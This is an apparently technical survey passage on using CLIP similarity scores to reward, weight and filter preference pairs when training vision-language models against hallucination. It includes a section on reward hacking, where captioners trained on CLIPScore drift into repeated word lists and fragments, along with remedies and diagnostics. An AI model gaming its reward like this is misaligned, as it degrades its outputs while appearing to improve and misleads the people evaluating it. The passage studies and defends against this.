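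In this model, the response with the highest reward is

$$y_w=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,U_1U_1^\top x_v+V_1x_v+V_2x_t$$

where $U_1U_1^\top x_v$ is the part of the image that CLIP's embedding captures. (The exact coefficient is half as large, which doesn't affect the argument.) The preferred response is thus the policy's usual one with the image given extra weight. The theorem supposes that the correct response depends mainly on the image and the policy's response mainly on the prompt. It concludes that some weight on similarity then gives a better policy in the next round than no weight at all.

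The symbol $\lambda$ has different meanings in the method and the theorem. In the method, it is the weight on similarity, so $\lambda=1$ means similarity alone. In the theorem, $\lambda=1$ means that the reward leaves similarity out, and the proof gives similarity the weight $1-\lambda$. A reader who applied the method's definition to the theorem would conclude that mixing beats similarity alone. The ablation supports that claim too, but the proof doesn't cover it.

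The result is unsurprising given its assumptions. If a policy relies too little on the image, rewarding agreement with the image will help, as long as the reward measures agreement correctly. The theorem ensures this by assuming that with unlimited data CLIP's embeddings exactly recover the signal behind each image and text. The proof then passes the image and the response through the same matrix $U_1$, so whatever the embeddings capture points in the same direction for both. Koishigarina and colleagues found that this does not hold for which colour belongs to which object, a bag-of-words bias that the theorem's assumption rules out.

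The proof also indicates where CSR should fail. The bound on the remaining error contains the factor $I-U_1U_1^\top$, which isolates the part of the image that the embedding misses. Giving similarity more weight does not reduce the error from that part. If posture and spatial relations belong to it, as the tests on "left" and "right" suggest, the theorem predicts no improvement there. For swapped colours, the ranking of the two sentences depends on the likelihood, so CLIP does not correct a policy that assigns higher likelihood to orange dogs in black vests.

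The theorem also doesn't give the size of the benefit or a good value of $\lambda$, and it doesn't cover sentences. It assumes that the trained policy always produces the highest-reward response, which real DPO doesn't achieve.

### Other policies and later methods

LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in almost half of its captions, so it had a lot of room to improve. Zhou and colleagues also applied CSR to Vila 7B, which hallucinated in 31.0% of its captions at the start and 28.0% after three rounds, a difference of 15 captions out of 500. The share of invented objects fell from 8.8% to 7.9% in the first round, then rose again to 8.2%. Vila improved more on other tasks, for example from 57.8 to 62.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. CSR therefore seems to transfer to a second policy as a general method, but it may greatly reduce hallucination only in policies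 that hallucinate a lot.

Some later self-rewarding methods use no outside scorer. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) discusses CSR alongside methods that reward a model for its own confidence or for verifying its own solutions. One of them, RLIF, matches a standard reinforcement-learning method and generalizes better to unfamiliar problems. Confidence may be a reasonable guide in problems where confident answers tend to be correct. But a vision-language model can be confident that there is a chair in a kitchen when the image shows none, and the poor results with a low weight on similarity suggest that confidence alone would do little to improve image descriptions.

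Others keep CLIP and change what they ask it to predict. CSR judges each sentence by its own score, although a harmless sentence can lead the policy into describing things that aren't there. VisVM, which Wang (2025), in *Scaling Inference Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual*, introduced, is a model that estimates how well the rest of the description will match the image. It learns from the relation

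$$V(s_i)\approx R_I(s_i)+0.9\,V(s_{i+1})$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the value of a sentence and $s_{i+1}$ is the sentence that follows it. Suppose one opening sentence has a similarity score of 32 and leads to two sentences that score 24, while another scores 30 and leads to two more that score 30. The first looks better on its own, but its value is 73, compared with 81 for the second.

This value doesn't include the policy's likelihood, which matters only because it affects which sentences the policy proposes. VisVM also inherits CLIP's weaknesses, such as failing to detect swapped colours. Since similarity scores are positive, the value tends to be higher for longer descriptions unless training corrects for this.

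Training VisVM took 378,000 examples and 50 hours on eight A100s, according to the supplement to Wang's *Scaling Inference Time Search* (2025). CSR needs only a few hours on one card, and VisVM's search also adds computation for every image. The main policy was LLaVA-Next-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. Wang compared VisVM with CSR and other earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, because those methods had used it, so the comparison doesn't show how CSR would perform on the newer model.

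## Weighting and filtering existing preference pairs

When another source, such as human annotators or GPT-4V, has already labeled which response in each pair is better, the contrastive scorer only determines how much weight each pair gets. Its errors then do less harm, because they can give a good pair too little weight or a bad pair too much, but they can't reverse a label.

### A separate β for each pair

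The idea comes from text-only models. In *$\beta$-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Pythia-1.4B separately on pairs with a small gap in quality between the two responses and on pairs with a wide gap. On the small-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 33%. On the wide-gap pairs, a higher β tended to help. They adjust β for each batch because they found that setting it for each pair could make training unstable.

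*DA-DPO* does set β for each pair, but fixes the values before training. It first takes the score gap $g$, preferred minus rejected, and normalizes it over the dataset:

$$\hat g=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of all gaps, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gaps are roughly normal, $\hat g$ is close to the pair's rank, from 0 for the lowest gap to 1 for the highest. The lowest gaps are negative, meaning the rejected response has a higher CLIP score than the chosen one.

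A second estimate, $\hat\ell$, comes from LLaVA-1.5 7B. It is the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, normalized in the same way. DA-DPO combines the two into a multiplier:

$$\hat\beta=1+\frac{a_C\,\hat g+a_L\,\hat\ell}{a_C+a_L},\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma(\hat\beta\,m)$$

The weights $a_C$ and $a_L$ are the shares of pairs on which CLIP and LLaVA, respectively, agree with the label, and $m$ is the usual DPO margin with β = 0.2. The effective β therefore ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. Without the added 1, the effective β could approach zero and training might collapse.

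The main training data are 180,000 pairs from a dataset called BPO. Its rejected responses come from a model that saw a weakened image, or from a language model that inserted errors. On BPO's captions, CLIP agrees with 89% of the labels and LLaVA with 51%. On questions about images, the order reverses, with 59% for CLIP and 85% for LLaVA. (These figures are for EVA-CLIP 8B, a much larger scorer than the ViT-L/14 used in the main experiments.)

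CLIP agrees with only 64% of the labels on the captions in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V rated responses by several models. The 64% figure is probably a better guide than the 89% figure to how well CLIP would label responses that models wrote without deliberate interference.

### How a higher β holds a pair back

The paper describes its method as down-weighting easy pairs, but this is true only later in training. Let $D$ be the amount by which the preferred response has gained log-probability on the rejected one since training began. The DPO gradient weight given earlier is then

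$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$$

At the start, $D=0$ and the gradient weight is β/2, so an easy pair with β = 0.4 has twice the weight of a hard pair with β = 0.2. Once $D$ passes about 4.4 for both pairs, the hard pair has the larger weight, and the easy pair's weight fades quickly. DA-DPO thus learns the easy pairs fast, after which they have little effect on training.

### What the weighting adds

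The table shows AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, along with accuracy on SEED-Bench, a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images that tests general ability.

| Training | CHAIR | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination | $F_1$, yes/no questions | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.5 | 58.4 | 35.7 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
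| Plain DPO, β = 0.2 | 4.8 | 58.5 | 30.0 | 83.4 | 47.9 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.3 | 4.9 | 56.6 | 29.4 | 84.4 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO, CLIP gap only | 4.7 | 58.0 | 31.9 | 85.2 | 63.8 |
| DA-DPO, likelihood gap only | 4.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 85.3 | 64.3 |
| DA-DPO, both | 4.3 | 57.4 | 28.0 | 85.6 | 64.8 |

DA-DPO lowers the share of descriptions with a hallucination by 7.7 points in the paper's main comparison, which is with plain DPO at β = 0.1. But the normalized gaps average about one half, so DA-DPO's effective β averages about 0.3. Plain DPO at β = 0.3 achieves 6.3 of those 7.7 points. The remaining 1.4 points amount to 14 of AMBER's 1,004 descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

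CLIP alone does slightly worse on this measure than plain DPO at β = 0.3 (31.9% against 29.4%), assuming the CLIP-only run used the same base β as the full method. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that CLIP's weighting reduces hallucination in descriptions more than a higher β would.

CLIP weighting more clearly helps preserve general ability. Plain DPO loses at least 8 points on SEED-Bench at every β tested, while the CLIP-weighted version loses about 2. Computing CLIP scores for the whole dataset also takes only 0.7 hours on one A100, compared with 40 hours for LLaVA's likelihoods.

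Even this gain is sensitive to implementation choices. Replacing ViT-L/14 with EVA-CLIP 8B lowered the full method's SEED-Bench accuracy from 64.8% to 56.2%, within the range of plain DPO, and raised the hallucination rate to 31.8%. But when LLaVA-OneVision 7B supplied the likelihoods, the same EVA-CLIP scorer gave the lowest hallucination rate, 25.5%. These differences are as large as the effects the paper reports, although it calls performance "similar" across these choices. Replacing the normal distribution with plain ranks also raised the hallucination rate from 28.0% to 31.3%, though this change should have little effect.

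DA-DPO also beat plain DPO on two other sources of labels. With 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, the hallucination rate was 29.7% with DA-DPO and 34.5% with plain DPO. With 10,000 human-labelled pairs, the rates were 27.6% and 33.7%. The difference in β probably explains part of these gains too. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL 3B, training with DA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate from 48.8% to 42.3%, but coverage fell from 68.0% to 57.6% and the POPE score from 88.6 to 80.6.

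### Training on one quarter of the gaps at a time

Another experiment avoids the problem with β by using plain DPO throughout. It divides the BPO pairs into four equal groups by the gap in their CLIP scores and trains a separate LLaVA on each group. Object HalBench checks detailed descriptions for invented objects, much as CHAIR does.

| Training pairs | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER $F_1$ | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination |
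|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps | 37.6 | 86.8 | 41.3 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 86.2 | 43.0 |
| Third quarter | 37.9 | 85.7 | 51.0 |
| Largest gaps | 38.9 | 85.6 | 52.7 |

On Object HalBench, the untrained model hallucinated in 54.7% of its responses, so it learned almost nothing from the pairs with the largest gaps. The groups barely differ on the AMBER descriptions.

CLIP scores the rejected response higher in roughly a quarter of BPO's pairs. If the groups follow the signed gap in the formula, the quarter with the smallest gaps must consist almost entirely of these pairs. The first result would then mean that pairs CLIP would have labelled the wrong way round were among the most useful for training.

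Deleting the easy pairs works less well. With the easiest 25% by the combined measure removed, plain DPO produced hallucinations in 37.8% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 35.7% when trained on the full data, and SEED-Bench accuracy fell to 51.1%. But the hallucination rate on Object HalBench improved from 43.3% to 38.3%. The paper attributes the mixed results to the loss of useful variety along with the easy pairs.

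### An earlier version that scores sub-sentences

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA*, had already used CLIP to set β, on 22,000 labelled pairs from RLAIF-V. A language model splits both responses into short sub-sentences, which avoids CLIP's length limit. A softmax over all the sub-sentence scores turns them into probabilities, and the difference between the preferred response's total and the rejected one's total, $\delta$, sets

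$$\beta_D=0.1\cdot\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the dataset mean. This keeps the average β near 0.1, so the comparison with plain DPO is fairer than in *DA-DPO*. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's responses with a hallucination was 21.7% after plain DPO and 17.5% with the CLIP-based β. A rule based on the policy's own reward gaps in each batch did better, at 12.0%, and the two together reached 9.1%.

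It is unclear how much of the 4-point gain comes from image-text similarity, because Lu and colleagues do not specify the scale of the similarity scores. Plain cosines would give nearly equal softmax probabilities, so $\delta$ would depend mostly on how many sub-sentences each response has. For example, if four preferred sub-sentences have a cosine of 0.30 and six rejected ones have 0.20, $\delta$ is −0.15, even though the preferred response fits the image far better. If the scores were multiplied by 100, $\delta$ would be almost 1.

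### Keeping the largest gap or holding it back

CLIP-DPO (Ouali et al.) also describes the gap as a measure of a pair's difficulty, but uses it to select the easy pairs. For each image, it keeps only the pair with the largest gap, provided that gap is above 2.0.

Both rules make sense for their own labels. At the start of training, the value of a pair with gap $g$ is roughly

$$\big(a(g)-\tfrac12\big)\,h(g)$$

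where $a(g)$ is the probability that its label is right and $h(g)$ is how much the policy still has to learn from it. If the scorer makes the labels, $a(g)$ is near one half when the gap is near zero, so small-gap pairs are worthless however much they might have taught. If the labels come from a trusted source, $a(g)$ is high for every gap and only $h(g)$ matters. It probably falls as the gap grows, because a policy seldom confuses a dog with a cat.

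The example of the dog in the orange vest illustrates both rules. In each pair below, the preferred caption is the correct one, "A black dog in an orange vest standing on grass", and each pair is the only one for its image. The gaps are invented values on the 100-point scale, from a hypothetical dataset with a mean gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. For simplicity, DA-DPO uses only CLIP here.

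| Error in the rejected caption | Score gap | CLIP-DPO's rule | DA-DPO's β | Gradient weight at the start | Gradient weight at $D=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" for "dog" | +6.0 | keep, correct label | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.008 |
| orange dog, black vest | +0.1 | drop | 0.25 | 0.126 | 0.019 |
| added orange ball | −2.4 | keep, reversed label | 0.21 | 0.107 | 0.023 |

CLIP-DPO trains the model to tell a dog from a cat and to mention the ball, but teaches it nothing about the swapped colours. DA-DPO keeps the correct labels for all three pairs. Late in training, it gives the ball pair almost three times as much weight as the cat pair.

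This advantage depends on the labels being right. Suppose they are right 95% of the time and CLIP is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the label is wrong in 14% of cases, so the pair is still worth using. If the labels are only 80% right, this rises to 43%. DA-DPO then gives its lowest β, which lets the model move furthest from the reference model, to pairs whose labels are only slightly better than chance.

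Wu and colleagues warn of the same problem in text-only data. They measure the gap between responses by the policy's own reward, suspect labelling errors where that reward is much higher for the rejected response, and filter out pairs at both extremes. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) applies a similar rule to 5,733 vision-language pairs, keeping those in the middle 95% by the reference model's likelihood gap. It uses no contrastive scorer, but the same rule could filter pairs by their contrastive score gap, a sensible precaution when label quality is uncertain.

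### When ignoring word order helps

Bag-of-words bias makes a scorer poor at detecting swapped colours, but this weakness may be useful for weighting pairs. In the table, CLIP scores the caption with the orange dog in the black vest almost the same as the correct caption, so DA-DPO treats the pair as hard and lets the policy keep learning from it. CLIP doesn't need to identify the correct caption, because that label comes from elsewhere.

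However, a pair with a small gap may not contain anything difficult. Two harmless paraphrases also have a small gap, and so do long responses that differ only beyond CLIP's input limit. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often the second case occurs in 22,000 pairs of real and altered captions, which average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration lies beyond the limit and the gap is exactly zero. DA-DPO also cuts off long responses, so it would treat such a pair as fairly hard even if the rejected response invented an object. The bias also helps less if the responses differ in other ways. If the response with swapped colours also invents an object and CLIP detects that error, the gap is large and DA-DPO limits how much the model learns from the whole pair, including the colours.

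The evidence that swaps benefit is weak. The quarter of BPO with the smallest gaps gave the highest $F_1$ on AMBER, where more than half the questions concern attributes, but it beat the quarter with the largest gaps by only 1.2 points. *DA-DPO* gives no separate results for attributes and relations. A direct test would add correctly labelled swap pairs to the training data, compare DA-DPO with plain DPO at the same average β, and evaluate both on SugarCrepe-style swaps.

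### Accepting and rejecting data by score

Some methods use a contrastive score only to decide which pairs to keep. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) builds preference pairs for training an image generator, in which a real COCO photograph is preferred to an image that the model Janus-Pro-7B generated from the photograph's caption. It keeps only the pairs in which CLIP gives the photograph the higher score, 288 out of about 400. A photograph almost certainly fits its own caption, so many of the discarded pairs may have had correct labels, and by DA-DPO's logic they could have been the most instructive ones.

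Filtering by the CLIP score of the preferred caption alone was no better than choosing captions at random in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which trained a reward model (a model that learns to judge responses) on different quarters of the data. On the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench, the model scored 0.685 when trained on the quarter with the highest CLIP scores, 0.678 with the lowest-scoring quarter and 0.698 with a random quarter. The random quarter also gave the best result on a second benchmark.

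Oh and Hwang filtered ordinary captions instead of preference pairs. They used F-CLIPScore, which averages the scores of a caption and its nouns, to remove the worst-scoring part of LLaVA's pretraining data. They then trained only the adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model. The table shows POPE accuracy after removing different shares of the data. Without filtering, accuracy was 50.6%.

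| Scorer used for filtering | 20% removed | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIPScore | 52.2 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 50.0 |
| F-CLIPScore | 51.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 51.8 |
| CLIPScore, CLIP fine-tuned on OHD-Caps | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 52.6 |

Oh and Hwang emphasize the 55.5% result, which is 4.9 points higher than with no filtering. But guessing gets 50% on POPE, and nearly every result in the table is close to that. The two neighbouring results for F-CLIPScore are 51.6% and 50.6%, so there is no trend to suggest that 30% is the best setting. The 15 filtered results have a mean of 51.0% and a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The best of 15 random draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would average about 54.3%, not far below 55.5%.

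The models also lacked instruction tuning, the stage that trains them to answer questions, because Oh and Hwang didn't have the computing resources to run it. A fully trained LLaVA-1.5 scores about 86 on POPE. An accuracy near 50% may reflect a model that can't yet answer yes/no questions, regardless of how well it processes the image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that filtering by F-CLIPScore reduces hallucination.

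It also lacks a comparison with removing the same amount of data at random, which can itself raise scores. In *Your Vision-Language Model Itself Is a Strong Filter*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA on 25,000 of its 158,000 instruction examples, choosing those that a small network rated as hardest. On MMBench, a general benchmark, LLaVA scored 24.0 when trained on all the examples and 30.7 when trained on a random 25,000. The network's selection gave 30.6, no better than random, when its inputs were CLIPScore and two other ready-made scores, and 38.5 when it was given CLIP's full embeddings.

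## How training on the score goes wrong, and how to tell

A policy can raise its similarity score by describing a picture more accurately, but also in ways that make its descriptions worse. The risk is greatest when the score is the training signal. The clearest evidence comes from image captioning, where researchers have trained models directly on CLIP scores since at least 2022.

### Captions that exploit the score

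Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, wanted captions with more detail than ordinary training produces. Their captioner, a small transformer that reads CLIP image features, first learned from COCO's human-written captions for 15 epochs. Another 25 epochs of reinforcement learning followed. For each image $I$, the captioner wrote one caption $\hat c$ by beam search and another, $c_{\text{greedy}}$, by always taking the likeliest next word. The update followed the direction

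$$\big[R(\hat c)-R(c_{\text{greedy}})\big]\,\nabla\log P(\hat c\mid I)$$

where $R$ is the reward, in the simplest case CLIPScore. A caption therefore becomes more likely if it scores higher than the captioner's default.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Captions that retrieve their own image first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human captions only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9 |
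| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8 |

Training a captioning model with CLIPScore as the reward raised its CLIPScore by about four points on the 100-point scale, but its CIDEr score fell by about 90%. CIDEr measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same image. The model's captions contained more detail but trailed off into fragments such as "motion position area motionn".

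In the toy model that treats a caption as a sum of word vectors, the highest-scoring text is a list of words, not a sentence. "A black dog in an orange vest standing on grass" scores 91.4. Leaving out "standing", which has a small component in the image embedding, raises the score to 95.7, and "dog dog black orange vest grass" scores 96.9. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the score is highest when the text repeats each word in proportion to its component in the image embedding.

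CIDEr exaggerates the damage somewhat, because it also depends on style. In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) used a CLIP reward to teach GPT-2 to describe images. Their system, ESPER, scored 29.1 on CIDEr with an ordinary GPT-2 and 78.2 with one that had first learned the style of COCO captions from text alone. Repetition is better evidence of real damage. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) counted 11.2 repeated words per caption after training on CLIPScore, compared with 1.5 before. They report that the captioner seemed to start exploiting the score "within a few steps".

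All the remedies add a penalty for broken language. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder together with a small network that estimates whether a caption is grammatical. The ungrammatical training examples were human captions with words repeated, removed, inserted or shuffled. Adding this estimate to twice the CLIPScore brought CIDEr back to 71.0 and kept about a third of the gain in CLIPScore. ESPER leaves GPT-2's weights frozen and trains only a small network that feeds it the image. Its reward also includes the text's likelihood under a text-only language model, a penalty for repetition, and a Kullback-Leibler term that keeps the output close to ordinary GPT-2 text.

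Moratelli and colleagues instead fine-tuned the scorer, CLIP, to reject captions from captioners that had learned to exploit CLIPScore and a related metric. A new captioner trained on this scorer reached a CIDEr of 81.4, compared with 41.2 when the rejected captions were randomly damaged human captions. Its captions still had 2.6 repeated words on average, and a captioner trained for longer might find new exploits.

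Giving a surprisingly small weight to a second reward can be enough to keep training on the similarity score from going wrong. *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained captioners on a mixture of CIDEr and the score of a compressed CLIP model. With 70% of the weight on the CLIP score, CIDEr was 116.7, slightly higher than with CIDEr as the only reward, but it fell to 47.2 with all the weight on the CLIP score. Calibrated self-rewarding also did worse when the last tenth of its weight moved from likelihood to similarity.

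These captioners were small, and the update Cho and colleagues used has no term that keeps the captioner near its starting point. A large vision-language model trained with a reference model is less likely to produce gibberish than a fluent description with plausible objects that aren't in the image, which can also raise the score. Counting repeated words would miss this, so one should also check whether a measure that doesn't use CLIP, such as CHAIR, still improves as the similarity score rises.

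### Online training and a single round of DPO

Current online methods often use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an *advantage* relative to the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

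Among recent captioning papers that use GRPO, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) uses CIDEr as the reward, *VCap* (2026) compares each caption with a reference caption, and *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) sums separate rewards for coverage, the middle of the caption, its end and its length. Contrastive rewards appear in neighbouring tasks. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) uses CLIPScore to adapt an image classifier to unlabelled test images, and average accuracy over ten datasets rises from 64.6% to 70.5%. But the classifier chooses from a fixed list of class descriptions, so it cannot write text that exploits the score.

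*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) argues for using CLIP as a reward despite its weaknesses. It reports that training an image generator with GRPO on this reward improved counting and attribute binding, two things CLIP is known to do badly. It suggests this works because GRPO needs only the order of the responses within a group, and in a test with ten counting prompts, CLIP gave higher scores when the count was right.

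This is a fair point, because a reward that is right only slightly more often than wrong can still help on average. But preference labels also need only the order of the scores, and CLIP gets the order of "left" and "right" correct about half the time. A false object that tends to raise a response's score will raise it relative to the other responses too. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Four captions scoring 30.1, 30.2, 30.3 and 30.4 get the same advantages as four scoring 24, 26, 28 and 30, whereas CLIP-DPO would discard the first group because no two of its scores differ by at least 2.0.

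One round of DPO on filtered pairs applies less optimization pressure than online training because the policy generates all the responses before training starts. Suppose one description in 1,000 ends in a string of high-scoring words. With five descriptions per image, about 0.5% of images have such a description, so at most 0.5% of pairs can reward it, and a length filter may remove some of these. In online training, the updated policy generates each new batch. If each round of updates doubles the odds of the string, about half of all descriptions will end with it after ten rounds.

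Calibrated self-rewarding lies between the two, since it generates new responses for a few rounds. Its average reward levelled off after the second round. A single round of DPO isn't entirely safe either. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so the policy can shift probability to responses outside the pair. The policy can also still learn any consistent bias in the labels.

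*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, calls such exploitation *reward hacking*. One remedy it lists, GARDO, targets inputs where the reward model is uncertain, because scores there are often inflated. A similarity score comes with no estimate of uncertainty, but disagreement between two scorers could serve as one. If the average score from the training scorer keeps rising and the average from a second scorer doesn't, the policy is probably learning the first scorer's quirks.

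### An image encoder in common

Many policies use a CLIP image encoder, and calibrated self-rewarding scores LLaVA-1.5's responses with the same CLIP model that its encoder comes from. If that encoder gives two different pictures the same embedding, every caption gets the same score on both. If one picture shows a dog facing left and the other shows the same dog facing right, the preference label will be wrong for one of them, whichever direction scores higher.

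Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, collected pairs of pictures that are nearly this bad. According to *un²CLIP* (2025), the two pictures in each pair are close together in CLIP's embedding space but far apart in that of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Tong and colleagues looked for the visual detail that CLIP missed in each of 150 pairs and wrote simple questions about it, such as which way a dog is facing. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. A summary by CREATIS-Myriad (2024), also titled *Eyes Wide Shut?*, attributes the resulting errors of vision-language models mainly to the image encoder and notes that larger models alone may not fix them.

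In a related test, MMVP-VLM, contrastive scorers match such pictures with texts. It has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of detail. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averages 18.5% at 224 pixels and 20.0% at 336. At 336 pixels, the resolution LLaVA-1.5 uses, the model got none of the 15 orientation pairs right and one of the 15 position pairs. On colour, it got eight pairs right at 224 pixels and three at 336, but with so few pairs the difference may be chance.

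These results exaggerate how often the problem arises, since the pairs were chosen because CLIP fails on them. The policy may also have details that the scorer has lost, because LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors from different parts of the image, while the scorer compresses the whole image into one. Even with the same encoder, a scorer can still correct a policy that mentions a chair out of learned association when the encoder's output indicates an empty floor. This may be why calibrated self-rewarding works despite the shared encoder.

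The argument for using a scorer from another family is that it is less likely to make the same errors as the policy. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) found that aligning CLIP's embeddings with DINOv2's improved results on these difficult pairs, so other encoders capture some of the detail CLIP misses. But DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it can't score captions by itself.

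*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives little reason to expect SigLIP 2 to label invented objects much better than OpenAI's ViT-L/14, though it tests the encoders inside a policy, not as scorers. With the same language model, the best SigLIP 2 encoder averages 55.0 over eleven benchmarks and ViT-L/14 averages 49.8, but part of that difference comes from resolution. With both at 224 pixels, a SigLIP 2 encoder averages 53.1, and the two are almost equal on the object-hallucination benchmark POPE (89.4 and 89.2).

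SigLIP, another contrastive scorer, also performs worse than a scorer trained for the purpose. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) found that an ordinary SigLIP model guided LLaVA-1.5 less precisely than PaliGemma, a vision-language model fine-tuned on preference data, and lost more coverage for the same precision.

Researchers can find blind spots that the scorer shares with the policy by collecting errors that the policy makes in every sampled response to an image, correcting them by hand, and measuring how often the scorer ranks the correction higher. Tests built on the policy's own responses miss these errors because none of the samples contains the right alternative. If the scorer is right about half the time on these errors but does well on occasional ones, it probably shares the policy's weakness. Testing a scorer from another family on the same corrections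 would show whether switching helps.

### Fewer errors because fewer things are named

A model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) includes a baseline for LLaVA-1.5 7B that uses the raw similarity score from the model's own CLIP encoder. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 24.4%, but coverage, the share of objects in the image that the description mentions, also fell, from 51.0% to 41.7%. CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, rose from 7.8% to 8.7%.

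These figures imply that the policy dropped real objects at more than twice the rate of invented ones. Coverage fell by 18%, so each description names about 18% fewer real objects. The ratio of invented to real objects rose from 0.078/0.922 to 0.087/0.913. Combining the two changes gives a drop of about 8% in the number of invented objects per description.

Omission alone can make a policy look better. If invented objects occur independently of each other, and the policy leaves out mentions at random, then a hallucination rate of $h$ becomes

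$$h'=1-(1-h)^{c'/c}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the coverage before and after. For this baseline, the formula gives 30.9%, so random omission would account for almost half of the 12-point improvement. For LLaVA with CLIP-DPO, where coverage fell much less, it would account for about 2 of the 20 points.

Leaving out objects at random doesn't change CHAIR, so CHAIR and coverage together are a better test than the share of descriptions with an error. A policy that stops early can still lower CHAIR, because invented objects tend to come late in a description. Shortening the original policy's descriptions to the length of the trained policy's and recomputing CHAIR tests for this. If the shortened descriptions score as well as the trained policy's, training has taught the policy little more than to write less.

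### Preferences for length and style

DPO teaches the policy whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected responses, including features unrelated to the image. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) compares several sets of preference pairs by how much the two responses differ in wording and length. It also introduces a set of 30,000 pairs in which GPT-4o inserts a specific error into a correct answer ("six planes" for "four planes") and leaves the rest unchanged.

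| Preference pairs | Word-level edit distance | Average difference in length (tokens) | Preferred response is the shorter one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55 |
| Calibrated self-rewarding | 97 | 27 | 62 |

Preference pairs are biased when a difference between the responses correlates with the label. A large edit distance alone doesn't show this, because any two independently written descriptions differ a lot. In the pairs from calibrated self-rewarding, the preferred response is shorter in 62% of cases, by 29 tokens on average, and longer in 38%, by 23 tokens. Overall, preferred responses are about 9 tokens shorter. This is consistent with the 7B model writing shorter captions after training, but not with the 13B model writing longer ones.

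A policy that learned only "shorter is better" from these pairs would converge to a margin of $\log(0.62/0.38)\approx0.49$ by the formula for reversed labels, so even this modest imbalance can affect training. VaPR's pairs are more imbalanced by count, but when the preferred response is shorter, it is shorter by only one token on average, which leaves little to learn.

Wadhawan and colleagues also tracked how often the policy ranked the preferred response higher during training. This accuracy quickly reached 100% with POVID's pairs but rose gradually with VaPR's. They interpret the fast rise as a sign that the policy had learned from style and length. It could also mean that POVID's errors are more obvious than VaPR's, and we can't tell which from the accuracy curve alone.

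Training on VaPR's cleaner pairs improved LLaVA-1.5 7B on several benchmarks, but not on POPE. The model's POPE score was 85.9 before either method, 86.2 after calibrated self-rewarding and 85.4 after VaPR. On NaturalBench, which tests how well models combine vision and language, the scores were 12.7, 13.4 and 14.5, in the same order. The two methods also get their labels from different sources, so these results don't isolate the effect of style.

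A more direct check is to train a classifier to pick the preferred response in each pair from the text alone, then test it on new pairs. It can legitimately do better than chance, because certain objects are common hallucinations in any picture. But if response length alone predicts the label nearly as well as the full text does, the policy can learn to rely on length too, and one should balance the pairs by length before training.

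### Rewording that changes the label

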